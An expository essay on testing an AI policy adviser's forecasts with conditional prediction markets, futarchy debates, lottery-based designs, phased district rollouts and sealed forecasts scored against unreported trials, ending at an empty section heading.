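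Live tests can also harm people outside the study. If a system shortlists ten applicants and one is invented, a real person loses a place. An auditor can limit this harm by promptly declining any invitation. If the vendor later trains its model on past applications, the invented ones become part of the data. The auditor can limit this by giving the vendor a list of the false applications once the test is over.

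## Conditional prediction markets and whether their prices measure a policy's effect

Matched test cases can show that an AI adviser favours one party's bills, but not whether its forecasts are accurate. Before a ministry decides on a policy, a conditional prediction market gives it a second forecast, made by people who lose money if they are wrong. The ministry can compare this with the AI adviser's forecast.

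### The two contracts

Take the labour ministry whose AI adviser predicts that a training scheme will raise employment by five percentage points. To check this with a market, the ministry and an exchange would do the following:

1. The ministry chooses an outcome that it can measure whether or not the scheme goes ahead, such as the share of today's long-term unemployed who have a job in three years. The share of participants in work wouldn't do, because a rejected scheme has no participants.
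2. The exchange opens a market in an "adopted" contract, which pays one cent for each percentage point of that employment rate. If the ministry hasn't adopted the scheme by 1 June, all traders in this market get their money back.
3. The exchange opens another market in a "rejected" contract. It pays in the same way, but traders get their money back if the ministry does adopt the scheme.
4. Traders buy whatever they think is too cheap and sell whatever they think is too expensive.
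5. On 1 June the exchange cancels one of the markets. Three years later, the remaining contract pays out according to payroll records.

Suppose the scheme would take everyone in the group, and the "adopted" contract trades at 64 cents and the "rejected" contract at 62 cents. Traders then expect employment of 64% if the ministry adopts the scheme and 62% if it doesn't. If this two-point gap measures the scheme's effect, it casts doubt on the AI adviser's estimate of five points.

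The refund is what turns a price into an estimate. If a trader thinks the chance of adoption is $q$, her expected profit from buying the "adopted" contract at price $x$ is

$$q\,\big(E[Y\mid\text{adopted}]-x\big)+(1-q)\times 0$$

where $Y$ is the employment rate. This is zero when $x$ equals $E[Y\mid\text{adopted}]$, whatever $q$ is. She therefore needs a view on employment if the ministry adopts the scheme, but not on whether it will.

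For a yes-or-no outcome, the betting odds give the estimated probability. *Prediction market does not imply causation* (2022), by the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight, uses the example of a climate treaty. One person bets \$9 against another's \$1 that emissions will rise over ten years, and both take their money back if the treaty doesn't become law. If the market settles at those odds, the estimated chance that emissions will rise if the treaty becomes law is 90%.

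An exchange can also get such estimates without refunds by selling contracts on combinations of events. Hanson's 2002 slides, *Conditional Markets*, use the example of a troop movement and a war. If a contract that pays \$1 if the US moves troops and there is a war costs 6 cents, and one that pays \$1 if the US moves troops costs 20 cents, the estimated chance of war if the US moves troops is 6/20, or 30%.

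Without conditional contracts, estimating a decision's effect from market prices requires news that happens to change the decision's probability. Marginal Revolution's *From Prediction Markets to Decision Markets and Beyond!* (2026) describes a scandal about Graham Platner, a Democratic candidate in Maine. In a day, the market's probability that he would drop out rose from 9% to 96%, and the probability of a Democratic win rose from 54% to 63%. Dividing the 9-point rise in the win probability by the 0.87 rise in the dropout probability suggests that his candidacy was lowering the party's chance of winning by about 10 points. This assumes that the scandal affected the party's chances only through his likely departure. Conditional contracts would have provided an estimate before the scandal, when the party had more time to use it.

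### Hanson's proposal

The economist Robin Hanson first posted the idea of markets that advise on specific decisions, which he calls decision markets, on 25 April 1996, according to his blog post *My Best Idea* (Overcoming Bias, 2026). He combined two older ideas, that speculative markets pool scattered information well and that information is valuable mainly when it informs a decision. Open Philanthropy's notes of a conversation with him (2014) give two possible uses. An aid organization could fund whichever project the prices suggest would save the most lives, and a company's investors could see what its shares would be worth if the chief executive left.

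Hanson calls the use of such markets in government "futarchy". *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* (Hanson, 2000) summarises the division of labour: "Democracy would say what we want, while speculators would say how to get it." Elected representatives would define national welfare and oversee its measurement afterwards. A proposal would become law when market prices clearly showed that it would raise expected welfare.

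The later version, *Shall we vote on values, but bet on beliefs?* (Hanson, 2013), works through 33 design issues and argues that people who recommend policies because regressions suggest they will raise GDP should be willing to endorse similar advice from markets. This is a fair challenge to economists, but it also invites the usual complaint about regressions, that a correlation can be mistaken for an effect.

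### A policy that does nothing

The main objection to reading the price gap as an effect is that each price measures something slightly different from what the ministry wants to know. The "adopted" price is the employment rate to expect on learning that the ministry has adopted the scheme, written $E[Y\mid\text{adopted}]$. The ministry wants to know the rate that adopting the scheme would cause, written $E[Y\mid do(\text{adopt})]$, where "do" means intervening to adopt the scheme whatever the circumstances.

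Suppose the training scheme has no effect. A good economy and a bad one are equally likely, and employment will be 66% in a good economy and 58% in a bad one. The ministry can tell which is coming, perhaps from confidential tax data. It is more willing to spend when the outlook is good, so it adopts the scheme 90% of the time in good economies and 10% of the time in bad ones. Traders know these percentages but not which economy is coming.

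If the ministry adopts the scheme, traders can infer a 90% chance that the economy will be good. If it rejects the scheme, they can infer a 10% chance. The prices are therefore

$$\text{adopted: } 0.9\times 66+0.1\times 58=65.2$$

$$\text{rejected: } 0.1\times 66+0.9\times 58=58.8$$

The gap is 6.4 points, and none of it is caused by the scheme. The AI adviser's prediction of a five-point gain would seem confirmed, and even slightly low. If the scheme reduced employment by three points, the market would still show a gain of 3.4 points.

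The traders have priced the contracts correctly. A trader who thought both contracts were worth 62 cents would sell the "adopted" one at 65.2 cents and expect to make 3.2 cents on each contract that counted. Over many such markets he would only break even, because those contracts would pay out 65.2 cents on average, and he would lose money if he sold for less. Bringing in more traders, or better-informed ones, doesn't make the prices measure the policy's effect as long as the ministry knows more about the outlook than they do.

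The error can also make a scheme look worse than it is, since a government may well launch training schemes because unemployment is rising. If the ministry adopts the scheme 10% of the time in good economies and 90% in bad ones, the false effect is −6.4 points, so a scheme with a true effect of +5 points appears to have an effect of −1.4. With adoption rates of $a$ in good economies and $1-a$ in bad ones, the false effect is $8(2a-1)$ points. Even at rates of 60% and 40%, it is 1.6 points, about a third of the effect the AI adviser claimed.

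### The dispute

Hanson's 2002 slides list this problem as "decision selection bias". *Prediction Markets are Confounded* (Anders_H, 2015) gives an early general statement of it. In its example, the chance of a nuclear attack on the United States is 2/7 whichever candidate is elected. But a possible coup in North Korea is related to both the election result and the attack, so the market prices imply a chance of 1/3 if one candidate wins and 1/4 if the other does. Voters who followed these prices would be choosing based on a difference in risk that the candidates don't cause.

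Dynomight compares conditional markets to observational studies, which also can show a correlation without showing its cause, and gives an example from a real market that used play money. Its prices implied an 18% chance of a nuclear launch in 2022 if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine, and 5.4% if it didn't. These prices fit two explanations. Traders may have expected a no-fly zone to cause an escalation, or they may have thought that declaring one would reveal that NATO's leaders were aggressive and might do other dangerous things too.

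Some partial remedies come from ordinary statistics. If the outcome date is well after the decision date, the outcome can't have caused the decision, although a hidden common cause may still affect both. An exchange can also open a separate market for each combination of decision and economic state, such as "adopted, recession" and "adopted, no recession". To allow for ten yes-or-no factors, the ministry would need 2,048 markets, and it would still miss any factor it hadn't thought of.

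Hanson agrees that the bias exists but considers it manageable. In *Decision Selection Bias*, another post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he argues that it arises only when the decision uses information that the prices lack. His example is a board that knows exactly what its company's shares would be worth with and without the chief executive, while traders know only the range of possibilities. The prices can then favour keeping the executive even when the traders' own information supports dismissal. He calls this a worst case, and finds little distortion for most other relationships between the two share values.

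That comparison assumes a board that always picks the better option. The finding doesn't apply to the employment example, where officials adopt the scheme because the economy is strong rather than because it works. Governments often time economic policies by the state of the economy, so the bias is probably common in labour policy.

Hanson mainly recommends announcing exactly when the decision will be made, and either letting people with inside information trade or having officials publish what they know. In the employment example, publishing the economic outlook would eliminate the gap between the two contracts, because both would trade at 66 in a good economy and at 58 in a bad one. Real officials would find it harder to publish everything that influences them, since some of those influences are political and they may not be aware of others.

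### When the ministry has to follow the prices

Futarchy goes further and takes the decision away from officials. Dynomight argued in 2025 that this doesn't solve the problem either, using an example that Hanson describes and answers in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* (2025). Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B always lands on the same side, and there is a 59% chance that this side is heads. A day before trading ends, the exchange reveals which side coin B lands on. After trading ends, it flips the coin with the more expensive contract, pays \$1 per contract if that coin lands heads, and refunds bets on the other coin.

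Given what traders know at the start, coin A is the better choice. But a contract on coin B is worth almost \$1, because its buyer can profit with little risk of loss. If B always lands heads, its price will rise and the contract will pay \$1. If B always lands tails, its price will collapse, the exchange will flip A instead, and the buyer will get a refund. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* covers Bolton Bailey's test of this case in a real market on the betting site Manifold, where traders bid B far above A.

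The prices in that case were right by the time trading ended. In a variation, they can be wrong even then. Each day, there is a 1 in 30 chance that the exchange closes the market and flips a coin, and a 1 in 30 chance that it reveals what B is. Let $U$ be the price of a B contract before either happens. If the market closes first, the exchange flips B and the contract is worth 59 cents. If the reveal comes first, there is a 59% chance of \$1 and a 41% chance of a refund of $U$. So

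$$U=\tfrac12(0.59)+\tfrac12(0.59+0.41\,U)$$

which gives about 74 cents. When the market closes first, the exchange therefore flips the 59% coin instead of the 60% one.

Hanson accepts that the prices in both cases are badly biased, which he attributes to new information arriving after traders set a price but before somebody decides. To avoid this, he advises basing the decision on prices from a short, announced period. If nobody knows the best time to decide, the organization can hold a market at each possible date, with "wait" as an option.

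In early 2026 another critic argued that the bias would return anyway, because traders can use the decision to bet on the economy. Suppose traders believe that an expensive national monument would be approved only if traders were confident about the economy. Approval then becomes a sign of a strong economy, which raises the price of the "approved" contract and makes approval more likely. The belief is self-fulfilling, and the monument gets built even though it leaves the country worse off.

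This is a good account of trading in the weeks before a decision, when nobody knows which way the prices will go, but it is less convincing about the moment trading closes. If the decision follows mechanically from prices that everyone can see, traders learn nothing from the approval that they couldn't already learn from the prices. The winning policy's price can then be a fair estimate of the outcome under that policy.

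Traders have no reason, however, to correct the price of the losing policy once they are sure of a refund. If the "rejected" contract for the monument is stuck at 58 when it should be 62, a small trader who buys it gets her money back. Only someone who can buy enough to reverse the decision will profit from being right.

Dynomight's objection fully holds when officials make the decision and know things that traders don't, as when a ministry uses the market only to check its AI adviser. Hanson is right about the winning policy when the decision depends only on closing prices and no news arrives between the market's close and the decision. His answer doesn't cover earlier prices or the losing policy.

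### Why every option needs some chance of being chosen

The untested price can also give traders a reason to lie. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a company that will invest in either solar or wind energy, whichever has the higher forecast chance of a profit. The current forecasts are 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind. The last expert to take part agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 1/3.

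The company pays experts for improving the forecast of whichever option it chooses. If this expert is honest, the company chooses wind, and he earns nothing because he hasn't improved the wind forecast. If he corrects the solar forecast but falsely claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, the worse investment, and he expects to earn 2/9 of a point under a standard scoring formula.

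Chen and colleagues proved that no payment formula can guarantee that every expert's honest forecast has a higher expected payment than any other forecast, unless each option always has some chance of being chosen. Suppose solar is an option with no chance of being chosen, and two experts disagree only about solar. Both would expect the same payment for any given forecast, because nobody will see how solar would have done. Their honest forecasts differ, so those forecasts can't both have the highest expected payment on their own.

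If every option does have a chance, a simple correction works. Let $\pi_a$ be the chance that the company chooses option $a$, and let $s$ be the ordinary payment for a forecast $p_a$ when the outcome is $\omega$. The company pays

$$\frac{s(p_a,\omega)}{\pi_a}$$

This is inverse-probability weighting, which lets a small random sample represent all cases. If the company chooses solar 2% of the time, the expert's correction earns him 50 times as much in those cases, so his expected gain is still 2/9 of a point. He no longer gains by lying about wind.

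The chance can be as small as the company likes, but smaller chances mean larger payments when the unlikely option comes up. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (2011), by Chen, Kash and colleagues, shows that the sponsor's worst-case loss grows without limit as the chance approaches zero. Chen and colleagues also doubt that anyone would believe a manager who promised to risk hiring the slower of two developers to get good forecasts.

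The proof assumes that experts don't care which option the company picks. It considers each forecast separately, so an expert who trades several times might still mislead others and then profit from correcting them. The payments are also awkward to make on an ordinary exchange, where people buy and sell contracts. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) describes a version with tradable securities.

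### Deciding a few cases by lot

A ministry could use a simpler design, which Dynomight described in 2022. The ministry announces that it will roll a 20-sided die when trading ends. On a roll of 1 to 19, all traders get their money back and the ministry decides however it likes, including by looking at the prices. On a 20, the bets count and the ministry tosses a coin to decide whether to adopt the policy.

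*No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw* recommends nearly the same thing, with a 0.1% chance. (EDT is evidential decision theory, which judges an action by what it would be evidence of.) Despite the title, the two sides mostly agree. Both hold that ordinary refund contracts don't reliably measure a policy's effect and that contracts that count only after a lottery do. The post also argues that real institutions are already somewhat erratic, so ordinary prices reflect at least part of the effect. That is plausible, but the ministry can't tell which part.

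Which bets count matters more than how often the ministry draws lots. The table applies several rules to the training scheme that does nothing.

| How the ministry decides, and which bets count | "Adopted" price | "Rejected" price | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials decide, all bets on the chosen option count | 65.20 | 58.80 | 6.40 |
| A coin decides 5% of cases, all bets on the chosen option count | 65.04 | 58.96 | 6.08 |
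| A coin decides 5% of cases, only those bets count | 62.00 | 62.00 | 0 |
| Officials decide, but a lottery reverses 5% of adoptions, all bets on the chosen option count | 65.20 | 59.10 | 6.10 |
| The same, but "rejected" bets count only after a reversal | 65.20 | 65.20 | 0 |

Overcoming Bias itself suggests the random reversals. Hanson thinks it costs much less to cancel a few changes at random than to adopt a few at random, and expects this to give good estimates for rejected proposals. The table shows that it barely helps if the "rejected" contract counts all rejections, because ordinary rejections still greatly outnumber the random ones. A reader's comment under the post raised the same concern. If the contract counts only random reversals, the estimated effect of the scheme is zero, which is correct. This estimate applies only to conditions in which officials would have adopted the scheme,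 but that is often what a ministry wants to know.

The critic of early 2026 objected to lotteries too, arguing that if prices predictably influence decisions, traders must allow for this. That seems wrong for contracts that count only when a coin toss makes the decision, since traders get a refund whenever prices influenced it. The critic's more serious worry is that somebody who wants the policy can push up its price at little risk, because the bets rarely count.

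Lotteries work only for decisions that the ministry controls. It can't randomly decide whether a company sues it or a neighbouring country closes its border. Some decisions also shouldn't be made at random, and Dynomight gives the no-fly zone as an example.

### What a 2% lottery costs

Suppose the ministry makes 50 decisions a year and settles 2% of them, or one a year, by coin flip. Half the time the coin goes against the ministry's own choice, so the ministry ends up with a policy it didn't want about once every two years. If each such policy costs the public \$200 million on average, the expected cost is \$100 million a year, or \$2 million for each of the 50 decisions.

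If better forecasts save \$200 million each time they correct a mistake, they need to correct only just over one in a hundred of the other decisions to cover this cost. But markets may mostly change the ministry's mind about close calls, where a correction is worth much less.

The ministry could use a biased coin that picks its preferred option 90% of the time, as long as it sets the odds before trading starts and without using confidential information about the outlook. It would then get a policy it didn't want in one decision in 500 instead of one in 100. But bets on that policy would also count in only one decision in 500, so traders would pay it even less attention.

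Traders also lose interest on the money they deposit. Suppose a trader can buy an "adopted" contract for 60 cents that she thinks is worth 62, but has to deposit the full price three months before the decision. If she could earn 4% a year elsewhere, she gives up about 0.6 cents in interest by the time of the decision, compared with the 2 cents she expects to gain if the policy is adopted. This comparison leaves out interest after the decision, which the exchange could pay.

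| | Ordinary market, 50% chance of adoption | 2% lottery with a fair coin |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that her bet counts | 1 in 2 | 1 in 100 |
| Deposit needed for the same expected profit | \$1,200 | \$60,000 |
| Expected profit | \$20 | \$20 |
| Interest lost in three months | \$12 | \$600 |

In the lottery market, she would not correct the price. Raising the stakes further wouldn't change her mind, because the interest she would lose grows with the profit.

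Comments under *No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw* suggest a way round this. The ministry could run markets on all 50 of the year's decisions at once and announce that it will draw exactly one of them. The trader could then use the same \$60,000 to back bets in all 50 markets, since 49 of them will end in refunds. The lost interest would fall to \$12 per market, making it worthwhile again to correct the price. The ministry would need 50 decisions that can wait for the same date. Alternatively, the exchange could hold the draw the day after taking deposits, which would cut the lost interest to about \$7.

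A sponsor who subsidizes trading has the same problem. To offer traders \$10,000 in expected subsidies when the chance of paying out is 2%, it has to promise \$500,000. The post argues that an insurer covering many such markets could take on the risk for little more than the expected payment. Commenters objected that somebody still has to have the money available. An insurer with many independent markets needs to hold only a fraction of the total promised, so the extra cost is probably modest, but no such insurance seems to exist yet.

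### A forecast at once and a score after three years

On the day trading ends, the ministry has two forecasts and can't yet know which is right. The AI adviser might predict employment of 67% with the scheme and 62% without, while the market's prices are 64 and 62. If the traders relied on the same AI model or copied its published forecast, the market isn't much of a check on the adviser. The ministry could reduce that risk by keeping the adviser's forecast sealed until trading ends.

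Three years later, when the payroll records arrive, the ministry can score both forecasts for the option it chose, provided the adviser stated a level for each option in advance and not just "plus five points". But the ministry learns little from one result. If such forecasts typically miss by four points because of the economy, an employment rate of exactly 64% would shift even odds only to about 4 to 3 in the market's favour. It would take about 11 independent results like that to reach 20 to 1.

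The score shows how accurately the AI adviser predicted the level of employment, not the scheme's effect. Its forecast of 67% could be right because of an economic boom, even if the scheme did nothing. The forecast for the rejected option never gets a score because there is no outcome to compare it with.

A lottery market's forecasts can be scored fairly only on the decisions made by coin toss. In the example of the useless scheme, the market's "adopted" price is 62, which is correct for a scheme adopted by coin toss. But officials usually adopt the scheme in good times, when employment averages 65.2%, so scoring the market on those ordinary adoptions would make the traders look 3.2 points too pessimistic. With 50 decisions a year and a 2% lottery, the ministry gets about one coin-toss decision a year to score.

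## Checking AI policy advice with market trials, phased rollouts and sealed predictions

In October 2026 Britain's AI minister ordered changes to official guidance that had urged civil servants to limit their use of AI (Koopman, *AI minister updates guidance after 'don’t thank ChatGPT' advice to civil servants*, 2026). Officials can already ask AI systems what a policy would do. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) names three companies whose AI forecasters answer such questions, for example how a vaccine mandate would change the number of COVID deaths. In *How AI can transform policymaking*, Gilbert (2026) argues for using new tools because policies mostly fail when nobody has asked the questions that would expose their flaws.

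Gilbert's main example shows how little a government learns from adopting one policy once. In 2014 the UK Ministry of Justice split the probation service in two and, without running a pilot, handed low- and medium-risk offenders to 21 private companies, with payment by results. Reoffending figures take two years to arrive, and nobody could attribute them to a particular company. The ministry had forecast £10.4 billion in economic benefits. The share of offenders who reoffended fell slightly, but reoffenders committed 22% more offences each, and ending the contracts early cost £467 million.

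No area kept the old system for comparison, so it is hard to say how much of either change the reform caused. If an AI adviser had recommended the reform, the ministry would also have had only one result to use in judging the adviser's other forecasts.

### Decision markets in use

Much of the practical experience with decision markets comes from cryptocurrency projects. MetaDAO, a group on the Solana blockchain, uses markets to decide on proposals for itself and for other projects. Since November 2023 these markets have handled at least 96 proposals from 14 organizations. For each proposal, people trade the project's token in a "pass" market and a "fail" market, which work like the ministry's two contracts. The proposal passes if the average price in the "pass" market is higher by a set margin, which Blockworks' *Understanding futarchy on Solana* puts at 3%. Traders end up with tokens they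 can sell at once, so they don't have to wait years for a payout.

The sums traded on proposals are small but growing. According to Pine Analytics' *MetaDAO Q4 2025 Quarterly Report*, they rose from \$205,000 in the third quarter of 2025 to \$3.6 million in the fourth. Galaxy's *The State of Onchain Futarchy* counts 1,648 participants in the first four decisions of one project, Sanctum, but warns that hopes of free tokens may have inflated the number. Pine Analytics also reports a \$40.7 million rise in the market value of projects launched on MetaDAO, but without a comparison group of similar projects that use ordinary voting, this figure can't show whether the markets chose well.

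In 2025, Optimism, which runs a family of linked blockchains, compared a decision market with a committee. *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings* describes a contest in which traders and the organization's Grants Council each picked five of the same 22 projects to receive 100,000 of Optimism's own tokens. The grants were meant to increase the money users deposit in the projects' software. Traders used play money to forecast how much each project's deposits would grow over 84 days if it got a grant. After Optimism removed 4,122 suspected bots, 430 forecasters remained, and the contest recorded 5,898 trades.

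The traders and the council each chose five projects, including two that both chose. Deposits in the traders' projects grew by about \$32.5 million more than in the council's, mostly because of one project that the council had ranked sixth, one point below its cut-off. The traders picked the two fastest-growing projects, but they also picked the worst performer that either side chose.

Traders expected the five projects to add about \$239 million in deposits, but they added only about \$31 million. Traders expected \$59 million from their first choice, Rocket Pool, which added nothing, apparently because people misunderstood which deposits would count. Even without Rocket Pool, the forecast was almost six times too high. Optimism suggests that play money gave traders no reason to avoid inflated forecasts, and that some may have bid up projects to win them a grant.

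A council member objected that the council was a poor control group because it had received little more than a list of names, and proposed a random selection instead. Optimism replied that it had advised the council to follow its usual process.

The contest also didn't test whether the grants helped. Traders forecast each project's growth with a grant but not without one, so the ranking favoured projects that were growing anyway. Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis* compares projects just above and just below the traders' cut-off. Grants appear to raise deposits, but the effect is no longer statistically significant after adjusting for each project's earlier growth. With only five funded projects, the analysis could easily have missed a real effect. A lottery among the projects near the cut-off would have better separated the effect of the grants from growth that would have happened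 anyway.

Public policy has had much less of this. Alexander writes that prediction markets have been slow to try conditional questions, partly because refunds are a nuisance and partly because sports betting attracts more customers. Refunds also leave many forecasts unscored, as happened with the play-money market on a no-fly zone over Ukraine, because NATO never declared one.

### Thin trading, locked money and manipulation

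A ministry needs a reliable market price for the policy it rejects as well as for the one it adopts, but traders may not be equally interested in both. The cryptocurrency network Filecoin ran one market to predict which projects would get the most funding and another to predict which would get the least. *Resolving the Filecoin RetroPGF Round 2 Prediction Markets* reports notably more trading in the first.

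A long wait for payment also distorts prices. Suppose the "adopted" contract on the labour ministry's training scheme will pay 64 cents in three years, and the "rejected" one would pay 62. If traders can earn 4% a year elsewhere and the exchange pays no interest, the contracts will trade at about 57 and 55 cents. The gap hardly changes, but anyone who reads the prices as employment forecasts will be seven points too pessimistic. The exchange can fix this by paying interest on deposits. Optimism kept the wait to 84 days, which would be too short for a training scheme, since many participants would still be on the course.

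Someone who stands to gain from a policy can try to buy its approval. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* gives an example in which a consultant proposes that a cryptocurrency project pay him \$1 million for unnecessary work. Each token would be worth \$0.98 if the proposal passed and \$1.00 if it failed, and the proposal passes only if the "pass" price is at least 2% above the "fail" price. The consultant offers to buy "pass" tokens at \$1.02, overpaying by 4 cents on each. If other traders sell him 10 million tokens, he loses \$400,000 on them but gains \$1 million from the proposal. They would have to sell him 25 million to make the scheme unprofitable. If the proposal fails, he gets his money back.

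Betting heavily on a proposal has not always been enough to get it passed. In one of MetaDAO's early decisions, a trader named Ben Hawkins put about \$250,000 behind his own proposal to buy tokens from the group's treasury far below the market price. Enough people traded against him that the proposal failed.

Threats are harder to trade against. In another of the essay's examples, a company asks for an overpriced grant and threatens to withdraw its services if the proposal fails. The threat lowers the "fail" price, so the grant passes even though nobody has manipulated the "pass" price. An employer could likewise threaten to close a factory unless a ministry pays it a subsidy. The prices would correctly show that paying is better than losing the factory, but a government that always refused such demands might receive fewer of them.

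As a defence, the essay proposes letting people who own no tokens bet against a proposal, which brings in more money to oppose the consultant. It also proposes settling bets only when a lottery has made the decision, which removes the advantage of timing a proposal around news. Human reviewers need to check for vague proposals, unenforceable promises and threats, but they could abuse their power by passing their own proposals. MetaDAO already has similar reviewers. According to Blockworks, any three of six key holders can remove or cancel proposals.

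According to a reply to the essay, the danger is smaller than it looks because people who see one wasteful proposal pass will expect others to pass too. If they therefore value a "pass" token at \$0.92 instead of \$0.98, the consultant overpays by 10 cents per token, and buying 10 million tokens costs him his entire \$1 million gain. The essayist answers that one approval needn't make the next more likely, since each proposal has to pass the same test.

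A ministry loses little by having reviewers, since it would choose which policies to put to a market anyway. Low trading volume is a bigger concern, because a contractor expecting \$50 million from a scheme could afford to outspend the other traders in a market as small as MetaDAO's.

### Phased rollout across 40 districts

A phased rollout, the policy equivalent of a holdout, measures a policy's effects instead of asking people to forecast them. The Ministry of Justice could have introduced its probation reform area by area in random order. It would then have learned how the reform as a whole affected reoffending, though still very little about any one company.

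A trial during the real rollout also avoids a weakness of pilots. *The Economics of Scaling Early Childhood Programs* (List, 2026) explains that estimates from pilots are systematically too optimistic about policies at full scale, because the people and conditions in a pilot are often unrepresentative. For example, a national scheme that has to hire thousands of teachers can't be as selective as a small pilot.

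Suppose the labour ministry introduces a short training course in 40 districts, ten a year, in random order. It measures the employment rate of each district's long-term unemployed. With $n_1$ districts that have the course and $n_0$ still waiting, the smallest effect it can reliably detect is about

$$d \approx 2.80\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_0}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of employment rates between districts. If the raw spread is 5 percentage points, and a district's rate before the rollout has a correlation of 0.8 with its later rate, adjusting for the earlier rate reduces $\sigma$ to 3 points. The table follows the first ten districts and compares the result with the typical effects that Card and colleagues found.

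| Time since the first ten districts started | Districts still waiting | Smallest detectable effect | Typical effect on participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 30 | 3.1 points | 1 to 3 points |
| 2 years | 20 | 3.3 points | 3 to 5 points |
| 3 years | 10 | 3.8 points | 5 to 12 points |
| 4 years | 0 | no comparison left | |

The ministry would probably miss the effect in the first year and detect it in the third, just before the comparison ends. With so few districts, the true limits are a few per cent higher. These figures assume that everyone in the group takes the course. If only half do, a 5-point effect on participants raises the district's rate by 2.5 points, which is too small to detect. The course may also have less effect than the table suggests, since slides from Innovation Growth Lab (2026) describe such programmes' average effects as close to zero or small. Starting 20 districts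 at once and making the other 20 wait three years would lower the limit to 2.7 points.

Adding more people in each district helps little once differences between districts are the main source of noise. Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions*, give an example from a trial in rural Ghana that offered people cash for getting a COVID vaccination. They set aside a fifth of the villages, only ten or eleven for each version of the offer. In those villages, the larger payment seemed to lower vaccination by 6.9 percentage points, but in a sample three times as large it raised vaccination by 11.2 points.

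The ministry can now use the rollout to check the AI adviser's forecast that training raises employment by 5 points. If it measures a gain of 2 points after three years, with a margin of error of about 2.6 points, the forecast is just above the plausible range, which ends at about 4.6 points.

The measurement is wrong if districts affect one another. Suppose the course raises employment by 5 points in its own districts, but 1.5 of those points are jobs that people in the waiting districts would otherwise have got. Employment in the waiting districts is then 1.5 points lower than it would have been, so the comparison shows a gain of 6.5 points, while the net gain is 3.5. Some policies, such as setting an exchange rate or signing a treaty, can't be phased in by district because they apply to the whole country.

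### Sealed predictions

A ministry doesn't have to wait for its own policies to build a record of the AI adviser's accuracy. Researchers around the world are running trials of job programmes, taxes and benefits that haven't reported yet. The ministry can test the adviser on those:

1. It collects the published plans of trials whose results nobody has seen.
2. It gives each plan to the adviser, without internet access, and asks for the size of the effect and a range.
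3. It stores the answers with an outside body, together with the date and the model version.
4. When a trial reports, it scores the forecast against the result and against simple alternatives, such as predicting no effect.

A trial's result contains chance error, so even a perfect forecast will miss it by some amount. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, corrects for this by subtracting the expected chance error from the squared miss:

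$$(f-\hat{\tau})^2-\text{SE}^2$$

Here $f$ is the forecast, $\hat{\tau}$ the measured effect and SE its standard error. In the 40-district example, the forecast was 5 points and the measured effect was 2, with a standard error of about 1.3, which gives a score of 7.2. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of no effect would have scored 2.2. One trial is weak evidence of the adviser's accuracy. If the adviser's true rate of coming closer than a simple forecast is 60%, the ministry needs about 190 independent trials to show this reliably. At 70%, it needs about 47.

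Vivalt's own test is the closest thing yet to such a record for economic policy. It uses 1,459 questions about 36 papers, nearly all of which report randomized trials. The latest model tested, GPT-6 Astra, answered 862 questions about 21 papers released in or after May 2026.

| Forecast | Median error (standard deviations) | Average error (standard deviations) | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
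| GPT-6 Astra | 0.053 | 0.098 | 0.021 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.082 | 0.122 | 0.035 |
| No effect | | | 0.040 |

The model was clearly better than either simple rule, but its errors are large for a ministry's purposes. When about 60% of people have a job, one standard deviation is 49 percentage points, so the median error of 0.053 standard deviations is 2.6 points. The average error is 4.8 points, about the size of the effect the labour ministry's adviser predicted. Part of the measured error comes from chance in the trials themselves.

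The models also gave ranges that were meant to contain the result 80% of the time. For five of the six models, the ranges contained it between 75% and 83% of the time, and for the oldest, GPT-5.1, they did so 65% of the time. Predictions with wider ranges generally had larger errors, so a ministry could use the width of the range to decide which policies most need a trial.

The trials Vivalt could use may be unusually easy to forecast. Most of the initial 14,103 questions had no matching result in the papers. The models also read detailed plans, and their forecasts were generally better when the plans were longer. Ministries often ask much vaguer questions, about policies that may have no precedent.

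Human experts aren't a perfect standard either. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) draws on 53,298 forecasts about 100 research projects, 66 of which had results. It found that people overestimate effects on average, that expertise in a field doesn't make them more accurate, and that confident forecasters do worse.

### Simulated people

Another approach is to have a model play the participants and then compare the simulated groups. *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* tested this on 70 US survey experiments with 469 effects. GPT-4's predictions were about as accurate as people's pooled forecasts. An earlier version by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, gives a correlation of 0.85 between the predicted and real effects. But the predicted effects were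 systematically too large, which a high correlation doesn't rule out because doubling every forecast leaves the correlation unchanged. The method is therefore more useful to a ministry for ranking options than for calculating whether one is worth its cost.

In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to simulate foreign-policy decisions made by groups of equals or by a leader with advisers. The simulated effects had the same direction as the human ones in five of six comparisons. Random guessing would do at least that well about 11% of the time. The human results had been public since 2022, so GPT-4o may have learned them in training.

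Batistoni and colleagues got much worse results with vaccination trials in Sweden and Ghana. In Sweden, a payment of about 200 kronor raised vaccination by 4.7 percentage points in their benchmark sample. Four models trained on related studies gave effects of 45, 20, 8 and −5 points. Training the models on a small part of the trial made them more realistic, but they mostly reproduced that part's effects, including its chance errors. The models were GPT-4o and small open models, so the results are weak evidence about today's best systems. The results also don't contradict Vivalt's, because imitating thousands of individuals is a different task from forecasting an average effect directly.

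Accuracy can also vary by subject. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) cites research in which models predicted the results of economic field experiments but had blind spots about gender, ethnicity and social norms. A ministry should therefore check the adviser's record on discrimination policy separately from its record on other subjects, such as tax reminders.

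### Keeping the answers out of the model

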